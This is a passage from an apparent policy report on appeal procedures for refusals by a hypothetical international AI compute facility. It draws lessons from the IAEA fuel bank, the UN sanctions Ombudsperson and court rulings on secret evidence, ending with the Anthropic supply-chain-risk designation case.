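|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100 chips | 10^24 operations | Needs approval |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 operations, or 10^17 per second | 10^27 operations, or 10^19 per second | Needs a licence because of speed |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 operations, or 10^18 per second | 10^27 operations, or 10^20 per second | Below both limits |
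| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate threshold | 10^25 operations | Below the limit, but the chips may need licences |

The number of appeals would therefore depend heavily on where negotiators put the lines. With Aguirre's thresholds, the researcher would have nothing to appeal.

Under the offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each chip can perform a set number of operations before it shuts down or slows severely. The operator must then ask a national regulator or treaty body for a new licence. The authority could deny renewal because the risks had changed, because somebody had moved the chip to a prohibited country, or because the chip was "linked to a disallowed actor". The last ground resembles the ACCESS ban on people associated with listed organisations, and could be just as hard to rebut. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not explain how an operator could challenge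 a denial.

Timing would also matter more here than with an ordinary refusal. If a licence runs out in the third week of a four-week job, the chips stop while the operator is still writing the appeal. A short extension pending review would solve this for a harmless job, but it would give a dangerous one time to finish. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose another control, model locking, which would let a researcher complete the training but encrypt the result until an oversight body released the key. This might suit a disputed case well because the run could finish while the reviewer considered the objection, although the applicant might spend a month's computing time on a model that nobody could use outside the facility.

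*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause dangerous development. It examines five processes behind such agreements (scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives), and dispute settlement is not among them.

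Several of the proposals they review include a joint international laboratory, which would work differently from a pooled facility. Under Bilge's plan, for instance, only the joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 operations. The protein researcher would have to persuade its scientists to take on the project, and their decision would look more like a choice of research priorities than a refusal of access. Trager and others propose an organisation that would certify whole countries. Individual decisions would presumably stay with national regulators, and a refused firm could go to its own country's courts.

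Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof that would affect any appeal. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they restrict it. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety, though they accept that nobody can yet prove how a system reaches its conclusions. If there is little evidence that the protein model is either safe or dangerous, the researcher wins under Righetti's approach and loses under Miotti and Wasil's. The treaty would have to specify which approach applies, because otherwise the reviewer would in effect be setting policy.

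### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

None of these drafts has been tried, but states have pooled a sensitive good before and agreed on who could have it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, owns a fuel bank at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is made into fuel for ordinary power stations. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. The guaranteed reserve was meant to reduce states' need to build their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons.

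A member state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to its power station and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means. It must also have an agreement in force that places all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, the checks that material is not used for weapons. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest safeguards report that the state has not diverted declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning that state.

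The IAEA's Director General decides whether a state qualifies, using criteria the Board has approved. The criteria do not provide for an appeal, but a refused state could apply again or complain to the Board or at the annual General Conference. The IAEA's statute sends disputes about its interpretation to the International Court of Justice, but the state could not sue the agency there, for the same reason it could not sue the chemical weapons organisation. No state appears to have drawn on the bank, so there is no refusal to learn from.

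The criteria would still make many refusals easy to predict, because a government knows whether its safeguards agreement is in force and whether the Board is discussing its conduct. Its dispute would usually be with the Board, since the Director General would only be applying the result. A pooled facility could likewise assess the health laboratory against published conditions that the laboratory could check before applying. But if another government could make the laboratory ineligible merely by opening an inquiry, the laboratory would need a way to contest the inquiry or at least a date by which it had to end.

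The comparison with the fuel bank fails for the protein researcher. The bank's uranium is uniform and carries the same dangers whichever power station orders it. Inspectors know what a buyer could do with it and can account for it after delivery. Two computing jobs that use the same 500 chips for the same four weeks may carry very different risks, depending on their data and purpose, so the facility would have to judge each job separately. It would also have less chance to correct a mistake, because a finished model can be copied.

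The bank is also a supplier of last resort, for states that cannot get fuel on the market. Under a strict cap, the pooled facility could be the only supplier and would make decisions every week. Its charter could use the bank's eligibility conditions, but these would not help a reviewer decide whether a given protein model was too dangerous to train.

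## The UN sanctions Ombudsperson

None of the draft treaties gives a private person a way to contest a refusal, and the fuel bank deals only with governments. By contrast, anyone on the UN Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list can petition an independent official, the Ombudsperson, who gathers evidence, interviews the petitioner and recommends whether the name should stay on the list. This is probably the closest existing procedure to what the health laboratory would need, because the case against a listed person often rests on intelligence that a government wants to keep secret.

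### The list and the office

The list names people and organisations that the Council associates with Al-Qaida or ISIL (Islamic State). Every UN member must freeze their assets, bar them from travelling and keep arms from them. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides by consensus whom to add and publishes a short narrative summary of its reasons. People get no hearing before being listed, because a warning would give a real financier time to move the money.

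At first, listed people depended on governments to seek their removal. Later they could also send requests to a UN office, which forwarded them. Removal also required consensus, so a single Committee member could block it. European judges objected to the lack of independent review, most famously in the Kadi judgments, and in December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson through resolution 1904.

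The Council regards a listing as prevention rather than punishment. In a lecture published by the United Nations (2016), the Ombudsperson at the time explained that these sanctions should ideally come before a crime, while a trial comes after one. A compute facility's refusals would also be preventive, so its reviewer would face the Ombudsperson's basic difficulty of judging a risk when there may not have been any wrongdoing yet.

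### From petition to decision

A petitioner needs no lawyer and no particular form, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, and the office accepts requests in any language. Even so, lawyers assisted 64 of the first 111 petitioners. The Ombudsperson checks that the petition is complete and sends it to the Committee, and the time limits for the process then begin.

The Ombudsperson first gathers information for four months and can extend this period by two months. The Ombudsperson writes to the designating state (the one that proposed the listing), the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and any others that may have relevant information, asking for both evidence and opinions. A team of UN experts that monitors the sanctions also contributes information. If the designating state does not object to removing the name, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage.

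The Ombudsperson then holds a dialogue with the petitioner for two months, which can be extended by two more. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, as far as secrecy allows, and usually travels to interview the petitioner in person. *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Ombudsperson* (Kipfer Fasciati, 2021) describes a case in which the petitioner's own state warned that its authorities would prevent a meeting, so the Ombudsperson held the interview by video. In a later case, security conditions ruled out any direct contact with the petitioner, and the next Ombudsperson spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead.

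The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, which sets out the information, the arguments on each side and a recommendation. The UN translates it into its six official languages, the Committee's members read it, and the Ombudsperson presents it at a meeting. After the Committee decides, the Ombudsperson formally notifies the petitioner and encloses an edited copy of the report.

Richard Malanjum, Ombudsperson from 2022 to 2025, published the dates of his recent cases. The dates for cases 106 and 107 come from his *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024), and most of the others come from his *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* (2025). The outcome of case 110, removal from the sanctions list, is an inference. A UN notice in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) announced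 a removal on 9 June 2025 after a petition, and no other pending case was far enough along to be the one decided.

| Case | Sent to the Committee | Report submitted | Decision | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Kept on the list | 13 months |
| 107 | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 23 August 2024 | Removed | 14 months |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Kept on the list | 12½ months |
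| 109 | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 21 February 2025 | Removed | 14 months |
| 110 | 8 February 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 9 June 2025 | Removed | 16 months |
| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Kept on the list | 13 months |

In all six cases the information stage ran for the full six months. The dialogue took four months, the usual maximum, in five of them and nearly six in case 110. The extensions have in effect become the normal timetable. The sanctions stay in force throughout, so a petitioner whose name should come off the list waits more than a year with frozen assets. An appeal at that pace would take about fourteen times as long as the protein researcher's four-week run.

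### A test about the present

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing now. This test does not cover whether the Committee was right when it first listed the person, and its threshold for keeping the name on the list is fairly low. Both features matter for a compute facility.

Malanjum explains that he relies only on information gathered during the petition and makes no assumptions about what the Committee previously had in front of it. He may conclude that the evidence does not show the petitioner ever had a link to Al-Qaida. He insists that even this conclusion reflects the petitioner's chance to answer, which nobody offered at the time of the listing, and is not a review of the original decision. National court judgments do not bind him. If a state relies on a conviction, he examines the information behind it alongside whatever the petitioner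 has supplied since.

People can therefore get off the list because they have changed. Kuwait, for instance, told the office about a rehabilitation programme for its listed citizens. The government would support their petitions once they completed it. A compute facility could treat applicants similarly. If the health laboratory had worked for the army until 2023 and then cut the connection, a reviewer would assess the laboratory as it is today. The protein researcher could remove the toxin sequences from the training data and ask for a decision on the revised job, without first proving that the staff had misjudged the original.

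This approach is also easier for the institution, since the Committee can remove a name without admitting a mistake. However, an applicant who was right gets no finding that says so. This would matter a good deal to researchers in a field that the facility's screen flags too readily. Researchers working on protein models, for example, might each win their appeals while staff kept refusing similar applications, because no reviewer had told them their rule was wrong.

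The low threshold would cause the researcher more trouble. "Reasonable and credible" is a much easier standard to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt, as it has to be when sanctions are preventive. When the standard is applied to a person, it requires believable evidence of a particular link, which may well not exist. But a protein model might meet it merely because somebody could plausibly misuse the result, which is true of a great deal of harmless biology. A facility that borrowed the test would need to specify how likely and how serious the misuse must be, or the reviewer would end up confirming most of the mistaken refusals.

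Malanjum's view of who has to produce the evidence would help applicants more. He expects the designating state and others to answer a petitioner's reasons for removal with something beyond the narrative summary, or at least to explain why the summary still holds.

### When the Committee disagrees

Under the 2009 resolution, the Ombudsperson could set out the arguments but not recommend an outcome, and removal still required every Committee member's consent. If each of the 15 members independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a removal, all 15 would agree only about 21% of the time (0.9^15). The figure is only illustrative because real governments consult each other, but it shows how a unanimity rule can keep a petitioner on the list even when most members support removal.

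In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the default with resolution 1989. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 Committee members agree to keep them. If they do not all agree, any member can have the question sent to the Council, which then has 60 days to decide. The sanctions remain in force in the meantime. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays there unless a Committee member asks for its removal.

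Kipfer Fasciati called this rule, a form of reverse consensus, "crucial to the mandate". It turns what is formally a recommendation into something close to a decision. Its main weakness is that a single government can refer the case to the Council, a political body where five states hold vetoes.

According to the United Nations, the Committee had never overturned an Ombudsperson's recommendation as of May 2024. The decisions Malanjum reported from then until March 2025 also followed his advice. This is an impressive record for an official with no formal power to decide cases. It could partly reflect caution, if Ombudspersons avoid recommending removals that a powerful state would fight. Outsiders cannot tell, because the comprehensive reports are confidential.

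The dates in the table fit the rule well. The Committee settled cases 106, 108 and 111 on the day the Ombudsperson presented them, and all three names stayed on the list. Removal came 63 days after the presentation in case 107 and 60 days after it in case 109. The removal in case 109 took effect on 21 February 2025, but the Council's members did not agree on who would chair the Committee that year until the end of May, according to the United Nations' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025). If removal had required positive agreement, the petitioner might have had to wait for the members to reach it.

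If the two-member Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft used reverse consensus, a recommendation to admit the health laboratory would stand unless both the United States and China opposed it. An American inspector's suspicion would not be enough to keep the laboratory out. This protection might be too strong for either government to accept, since each would lose its veto over jobs it sincerely thought dangerous.

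### The record

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions. The Committee had decided 102 of them through the full procedure, granting 71 and denying 31. It removed four more people before the Ombudsperson's process finished, one petitioner withdrew, and four cases were pending. By 28 March 2025 there had been 112 petitions and 105 decisions, with 72 petitions granted and 33 denied. The removal in June 2025 would bring the totals to 106 decisions and 73 removals.

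The success rate, about 70% overall, has changed markedly over time. The United Nations (2016) counted 62 decisions by July 2016, only 12 of them refusals. Subtracting each cumulative count from the next gives the results for each period.

| Decisions | Removed | Kept on the list | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to July 2016 | 50 | 12 | 19% |
| August 2016 to mid-December 2021 | 15 | 11 | 42% |
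| Mid-December 2021 to March 2025 | 7 | 10 | 59% |

One plausible explanation is that the early petitions came from the weakest listings, many of them made in the rush after September 2001. Repeat requests from people who had already lost may also have lowered the rate. The last period has only 17 decisions, so a few different outcomes would change its percentage considerably. The 70% figure does not measure the share of listings that were mistaken, because some successful petitioners had probably deserved their listing and then changed, and people with hopeless cases may never have applied.

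The number of petitions is small for a list of several hundred names. Malanjum suspects that many listed people do not know the office exists, particularly in parts of South-East Asia, and he spent some of his time publicising it there. The office also has to notify people when the Committee lists them, but only if it has their address. In 2021 it asked one government for the addresses of newly listed people, but the reply did not include them.

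Names can stay on the list for a long time when nobody petitions. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) reports that the Committee removed seven entries in May 2026. Apparently nobody had petitioned for any of these removals. One entry was for Hassan Ghul, who reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012. The Committee had finished reviewing his entry in November 2021 and left it in place. His case did no great harm, but it suggests that an institution's own periodic reviews are a poor substitute for an affected person who can complain.

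### Secret evidence and the redacted report

Governments will not share intelligence with a UN official without some assurance about how it will be handled. The Ombudsperson therefore negotiates standing arrangements with individual states. Each arrangement sets the conditions for sharing secret material and how far the comprehensive report may reflect it. Without one, the Ombudsperson and the state have to negotiate these terms during a case, while the deadlines run.

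By September 2024 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements and one ad hoc, and the numbers were the same six months later. Kipfer Fasciati's 2021 list of signatories consists mostly of European states, plus the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Costa Rica. Syria had agreed to share information ad hoc. Neither China nor Russia was on the list. This would be a serious gap for a compute facility, since China would be one of the two governments best placed to supply suspicions about applicants. A treaty could close the gap by requiring members to sign an arrangement before their information can count against an applicant.

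An arrangement with a state lets the Ombudsperson, but not the petitioner, read the secret material. The Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality limits the state sets, so if the state forbids disclosure, the petitioner may have to answer a rather general question without learning what prompted it. The petitioner still benefits from having an independent person test the evidence, but this does not show whether the petitioner could have explained it away.

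Until June 2024, petitioners received a summary of the Ombudsperson's report at the end of the process. Under Resolution 2734, they now receive the comprehensive report itself, with redactions, whether or not their petition succeeds. Malanjum calls the result a nearly complete overview, with only security-sensitive information removed. His predecessor proposed the same change in 2021, but the Council renewed the mandate without it before agreeing to it in 2024.

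However, the petitioner receives the redacted report after the decision, 13 to 26 days later in cases 106 to 109. The report is mainly useful for a new petition, which must contain additional information, because knowing why the last attempt failed gives the petitioner a much better idea of what to add. In the winter of 2024–25, Malanjum returned one repeat request because it contained no additional information.

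Under the same resolution, the Ombudsperson immediately shares the full report with the designating state, the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and any others that supplied information, even if they do not sit on the Committee. Malanjum welcomes this because states want to know how he used their information. Still, the designating state can read the whole analysis before the Committee decides, while the petitioner receives only a redacted copy afterwards. The American export officials' letter is better timed because it gives reasons while the applicant can still change the application. A facility could sensibly use both, with an early letter to let the applicant respond and a redacted report to explain the result.

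Later applicants would also want to read reports from other cases. The Ombudsperson's office never names unsuccessful petitioners, and it publishes no reasoning even when a petition succeeds. Malanjum has suggested publishing redacted reports in successful cases, though he worries that governments would then share less information with him. A university that the facility had refused on suspicion of weapons work would probably welcome the anonymity. But if nobody could see how reviewers had treated earlier protein models, each applicant would have to argue its case without precedents, and inconsistent decisions would be hard to spot.

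### An office that depends on others

The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to answer. Seven states did not respond in the two cases completed between March and September 2024, and one did not respond in the three cases completed over the following six months. Some replies add little because they repeat the narrative summary or state a position without evidence. A lack of response may help a petitioner, since a listing is harder to sustain when no state defends it, but it also causes delay and can leave the Ombudsperson without information that would have cleared the person.

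Some governments apparently try to influence the outcome too. Malanjum wrote that states should not "attempt to influence or coax" him, and that he would not discuss the direction of his reasoning before circulating a report. The Council has told the Ombudsperson to take no instructions from any government, which protects the office at least formally.

The office's administrative position gives it less protection. The Ombudsperson works as a consultant to the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, which controls the contract, the travel money and much of the office's administration. Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff, but he still thought the underlying problems were unresolved. In early 2025 his contract became less certain because the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. A reviewer in this position may look dependent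 even when deciding every case honestly.

The UN's shortage of cash has also delayed individual cases. In one, probably case 110 judging by the dates, the office had no travel money, so Malanjum had to cancel the interviews and missed the deadline for his report. The Committee allowed two extra months, with the petitioner's consent, and he made the trip when money became available. Translation has also slowed, which delays the acceptance of petitions and the circulation of reports.

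When there is no Ombudsperson, pending cases cannot move and the office can accept new petitions only informally. After the second Ombudsperson left in 2017, the post was empty for almost a year. Kipfer Fasciati gave more than six months' notice before he left on 17 December 2021, yet Malanjum did not start until 14 February 2022. Malanjum gave nearly seven months' notice before his resignation took effect on 1 October 2025, but a successor was approved only that month. This vacancy was probably short, although a new Ombudsperson also needs time to take over the files. Both men had asked for cover during absences, such as a deputy.

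The office also depends on the Council renewing its mandate. Guterres (2024), in *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, notes that the current mandate runs until 17 June 2027. Kipfer Fasciati warned that governments can bargain over the mandate's contents at each renewal, including the reverse consensus rule. The mandate covers only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People on the Council's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure, with no Ombudsperson whose recommendation takes effect by default.

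People with enough political influence can bypass the office. The Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* reports that the Council directly removed Syria's transitional president and his interior minister from the list in resolution 2799 of 2025. There were good diplomatic reasons for this, and governments would no doubt make similar arrangements for compute. A health laboratory might get its chips quickly through a well-connected ministry, while a university researcher waited for the interview.

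### A refused researcher before such an office

The most useful feature for the protein researcher is the right to petition directly. Malanjum stresses that the procedure belongs to the individual and that petitioners, not their governments, must take the necessary steps. The procedure shows that states can accept a private person's challenge to an international security decision without opening their intelligence files to the public. With the same right, a researcher would not need permission from an indifferent or hostile government.

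The office's methods suit the health laboratory's case better than the researcher's. The Ombudsperson travels to judge whether a petitioner is credible and what the petitioner now thinks, which could help settle whether a laboratory director still works with the army. It would reveal little about whether a protein model could design a toxin, because an honest chemist can propose a dangerous job. For a hazard case, the reviewer would need independent biologists with access to the code and data, and the researcher would need a way to answer them.

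The facility would also need more capacity for appeals than the Ombudsperson's office, which has accepted about seven or eight petitions a year since it opened. If a third of the 67 refused applicants in the invented example appealed in one year, the reviewer would have 22 cases, roughly three times the Ombudsperson's load. The information stage could be much shorter for appeals about a workload, because the code and data would already be at the facility. For appeals about a suspicion concerning the laboratory, the reviewer would still need a reply from another government, and a six-month wait would be hard to justify for a four-week run.

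A wrong recommendation could also be harder to undo at a compute facility. If the Committee removes somebody who later returns to financing terrorism, it can list the person again, although some money may have moved in the meantime. The facility could not take back a model that somebody had already copied. In the invented example, a reviewer who mistakenly recommended admission in a tenth of the 18 correct refusals would let through about two dangerous jobs, as many as the original screen had missed. Reverse consensus would make such a mistake hard to stop unless every government on the deciding body recognised it. The drafters of the facility's rules might therefore apply reverse consensus fully to refusals based on identity, and let a disputed hazard case go ahead only if the model could not leave the facility.

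## Courts and decisions based on secret evidence

The Ombudsperson can read intelligence that a petitioner never sees, so the petitioner has to trust that somebody tested it properly. Judges have often found this hard to accept. Courts in Europe and the United States have spent about 25 years working out how much a government must tell people when it acts against them on secret evidence. A pooled facility would probably be immune from suit in these courts, but their judgments are still the most detailed guide to what its own reviewer could demand. An applicant for compute would, however, have a weaker claim than most of the people who won those cases.

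### Kadi

In October 2001, the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and within days an EU regulation froze his assets in the EU. Nobody told him the evidence against him. He sued, and in 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had ordered.

The EU Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It claimed power only over the EU's own regulation, not over the Security Council. That regulation had to respect fundamental rights wherever the instruction came from. The EU did not have to warn Kadi beforehand, because a warning would have let him move his money. But it should have given him the reasons when it imposed the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. Without them he could not defend himself, and the judges could not review the decision. The Court left the freeze in place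 for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, then obtained the committee's summary of its reasons, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again. One allegation was that he had held shares in a Bosnian bank where people may have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. In July 2013 the Court ruled for Kadi. It found most of the allegations specific enough for him to answer, but he had denied them and the EU had no evidence to support them. The committee had already taken him off the list nine months earlier.

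Under the 2013 judgment, the authority has the burden of proving that its reasons are sound, but it need not produce its whole file. If it wants to withhold evidence from the listed person, the judges read that evidence and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges disregard it. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as a summary, and consider whether the evidence is less convincing because the person could not answer it.

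The judgment also favours the authority by allowing a listing to stand on a single reason, as long as that reason is specific, supported by evidence and sufficient by itself. The Court tied this to the preventive purpose of the sanctions. A person with one proven link to terrorism that justifies a freeze is still a risk, even if the other allegations fail.

A facility would probably want the same rule. Suppose it refuses the protein researcher because of toxin sequences in the training data, weak security and a doubtful collaborator. If the researcher disproves the last two, the toxin sequences may still be a good reason to refuse. But the rule gives staff a reason to list every objection they can think of. If each of three objections independently had a 30% chance of surviving review, at least one would survive about 66% of the time. The reviewer could limit this by making staff say in the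 original refusal which objections would justify it on their own.

After Kadi's first victory, the UN Charter required EU governments to enforce a listing that their own court would not allow. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson 15 months later, and strengthened the office in June 2011, nine months after the EU's lower court had ruled for Kadi in his second case. Courts elsewhere were also objecting, so Kadi's case was not the only cause, but the timing suggests that it contributed to these changes. In 2013, the Court of Justice still did not think the improved UN procedure gave listed people effective judicial protection.

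This pressure worked because the UN needed governments to freeze the money. A compute facility controls its own machines and can refuse a job without anyone's help, which leaves a national court with little to annul. An applicant might have a better chance in court under a stricter treaty that also required commercial sellers to honour the facility's refusals. Governments would have to pass rules to enforce that duty, and the applicant could challenge those rules much as Kadi did.

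### How much of the secret case

Kadi left open how much a summary must contain when the evidence really is sensitive. The main answers come from three cases about British security measures. The central issue in those cases is the gist, a summary of the secret case specific enough for the person to answer it.

After the attacks of September 2001, the UK detained without charge foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. They could appeal to a special tribunal that heard some of the evidence in their absence. In *A v United Kingdom* (February 2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that such long detention called for protections close to those of a criminal trial. The government could keep some evidence secret, but a detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give useful instructions to the lawyer who saw the secret evidence.

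The Court then applied this test to each detainee and found that five had received enough information. The government had told them, for example, about purchases of particular telecoms equipment and meetings with named people at stated times and places. The other four had not received enough. Two of them knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence of large sums moving, but the evidence connecting the money with terrorism was secret. The other two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to extremist groups.

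In June 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the test to control orders in *AF (No 3)*. These orders restricted where suspects could live, whom they could meet and when they could go out. AF had a 16-hour daily curfew. The Lords held that a hearing is unfair if the open case consists only of general assertions and the secret evidence is decisive, however strong that evidence is. The government could still withhold its sources and much of the detail. It could also avoid disclosure by giving up the order, as it eventually did with AF's.

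*ZZ*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in June 2013, concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived in Britain for about 15 years. After he took a trip to Algeria, the government refused to let him back in on security grounds that it largely kept secret. The Court said that the government had to prove that disclosure would harm security. Even if it proved this, it had to tell him the essence of the grounds, but it could withhold the supporting evidence where disclosure might endanger somebody or reveal how investigators worked.

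These cases distinguish an accusation from the evidence for it, which would help the health laboratory a good deal. "Suspected military link" is too vague to answer, but "Your toxicology unit tested samples for an army institute in 2024" would probably be specific enough, and the facility could say this without naming the government that supplied the information. The laboratory might then produce the contract and show that the samples were drinking water.

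Sometimes, however, repeating the allegation might identify an informant, for example if only three people knew about the tests. Under *AF*, the government then has to disclose the gist or drop the case. A compute facility would find it hard to drop the case against a laboratory it seriously suspected of weapons work. A gist works even less well for a dangerous workload, because the explanation may itself be dangerous to disclose.

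### Special advocates

The UK created special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found in *Chahal* that an earlier panel of advisers gave people facing deportation too little protection. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for the person who is not allowed to see it. That person usually also has an ordinary lawyer, who sees only the open material.

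A government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints the advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and the excluded person can normally express a preference. The advocate reads the open case and discusses it with the person and their ordinary lawyer. The advocate needs to ask about alibis, friends and bank accounts at this stage, although nobody outside the government yet knows which of them matter.

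The government then gives the advocate the closed material. After that, the advocate cannot discuss the case with the person without the court's permission. The person can still send messages, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge them. A request for permission generally goes to the government as well, so the advocate may have to reveal a line of defence to ask a question about it. Advocates have therefore rarely asked for permission.

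The advocate next argues for more disclosure, for example because some of the material may already be public or because the government may be able to release a document with the names removed. The two sides settle what they can, and a judge decides the rest. If the judge orders disclosure, the government can usually withdraw the material instead, but then it can't use that material and may have to concede the point the material supports. Finally, the advocate questions witnesses and makes arguments in the closed hearing, while the person waits outside.

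A special advocate can change the result of a case. In 2004 the special tribunal ordered the release of M, a Libyan detainee, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The appeal judges thought his advocate had made a real contribution, but they also said that an advocate could reduce but not remove the unfairness of secret evidence. One case does not show how often advocates help, and outsiders cannot easily measure this because the best arguments and the reasons for rejecting them may both be in closed judgments.

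The advocates are mostly unhappy with the system. In 2011, 57 of them objected when the government proposed to extend it to ordinary civil claims. They called closed procedures inherently unfair, and complained that they could not take instructions on the secret case, had no practical way to call their own evidence, and often received disclosure late. Their view deserves weight because few other people have seen both the open and the secret parts of these cases, and because the extension they opposed would have given them more work. Parliament extended the system anyway in 2013.

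That law required an official review after five years. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who had once chaired the special tribunal, published it in 2022, several years late. He viewed the procedure more favourably than the advocates did and did not recommend abolishing it, but he agreed that the advocates needed better administrative support and training, and easier access to earlier closed judgments. Without that access, a government lawyer may know how a court settled the same question last year while the advocate does not.

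A pooled facility could improve on the ban on speaking to the client. Canada's former Security Intelligence Review Committee let its security-cleared lawyers question a person after reading the secret file, as long as they did not disclose its secrets. An advocate for the health laboratory could then ask about all its customers in 2024 without revealing that only the army institute mattered. This requires skill, and intelligence agencies would worry about accidental disclosures.

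Clearance would be harder to arrange internationally. A British advocate needs clearance from only one government, but China would be unlikely to show its intelligence to a lawyer vetted only by the United States, and the United States would be equally unlikely to show its own to a lawyer vetted only by China. The facility might need a panel cleared by several governments. The protein researcher's advocate would also need a biologist's help, because a lawyer who cannot follow the hazard analysis can do little with access to it.

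### Ralls and the unclassified file

American courts have put more emphasis on releasing evidence that was never secret than on summarising secret evidence. The leading business case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, from 2014. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The committee, a group of departments that examines foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed the deal, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

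Ralls had been able to meet the committee and argue its case, but it did not know what evidence it was arguing against. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that due process required notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not require access to classified material or question the President's judgment about the risk.

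The court applied the rule again on 18 August 2026, to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Defense Department had put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies, then removed and relisted it on the same day in October 2024. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before relisting it.

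The department argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia replied that the department had not explained how a warning would let Hesai do this, and that Hesai already knew the department was interested in it. He also rejected the argument that the omission was harmless because Hesai had not identified evidence that would have changed the result. In his view, nobody could know what difference a reply would have made when the company had not seen what it needed to answer.

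Under the American rule, an applicant may receive much more than a gist or almost nothing. If most of the file is unclassified, the applicant receives the actual documents, which are easier to test than a summary. But *Ralls* does not guarantee a summary of the classified part, so a health laboratory might learn only that a case against it exists if the whole case is classified. How much an applicant learned would depend on how the facility classified its papers, and staff would have some incentive to classify everything. A facility could reasonably adopt both rules, releasing the non-sensitive material and giving a gist of the rest.

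### The Anthropic designation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the two February directives in a federal court in California, and the two courts reached opposite results.

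Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's case rested on a four-page memorandum. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its contract terms, but it had no notice or chance to object before the government barred it, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. Lin found that this violated due process and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

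The main risk identified in the memorandum was that Anthropic might switch off or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Lin thought the company could readily have corrected the mistake if asked. The government had filed its entire record publicly, so it could hardly claim a need for secrecy. The case is a good practical argument for giving applicants reasons early, because they often know facts about a system that the screening staff have misunderstood.

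The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Lin accepted that urgency can justify hearing a party only after the decision, as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but found none here. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had continued to pursue a contract with Anthropic immediately after announcing the ban.

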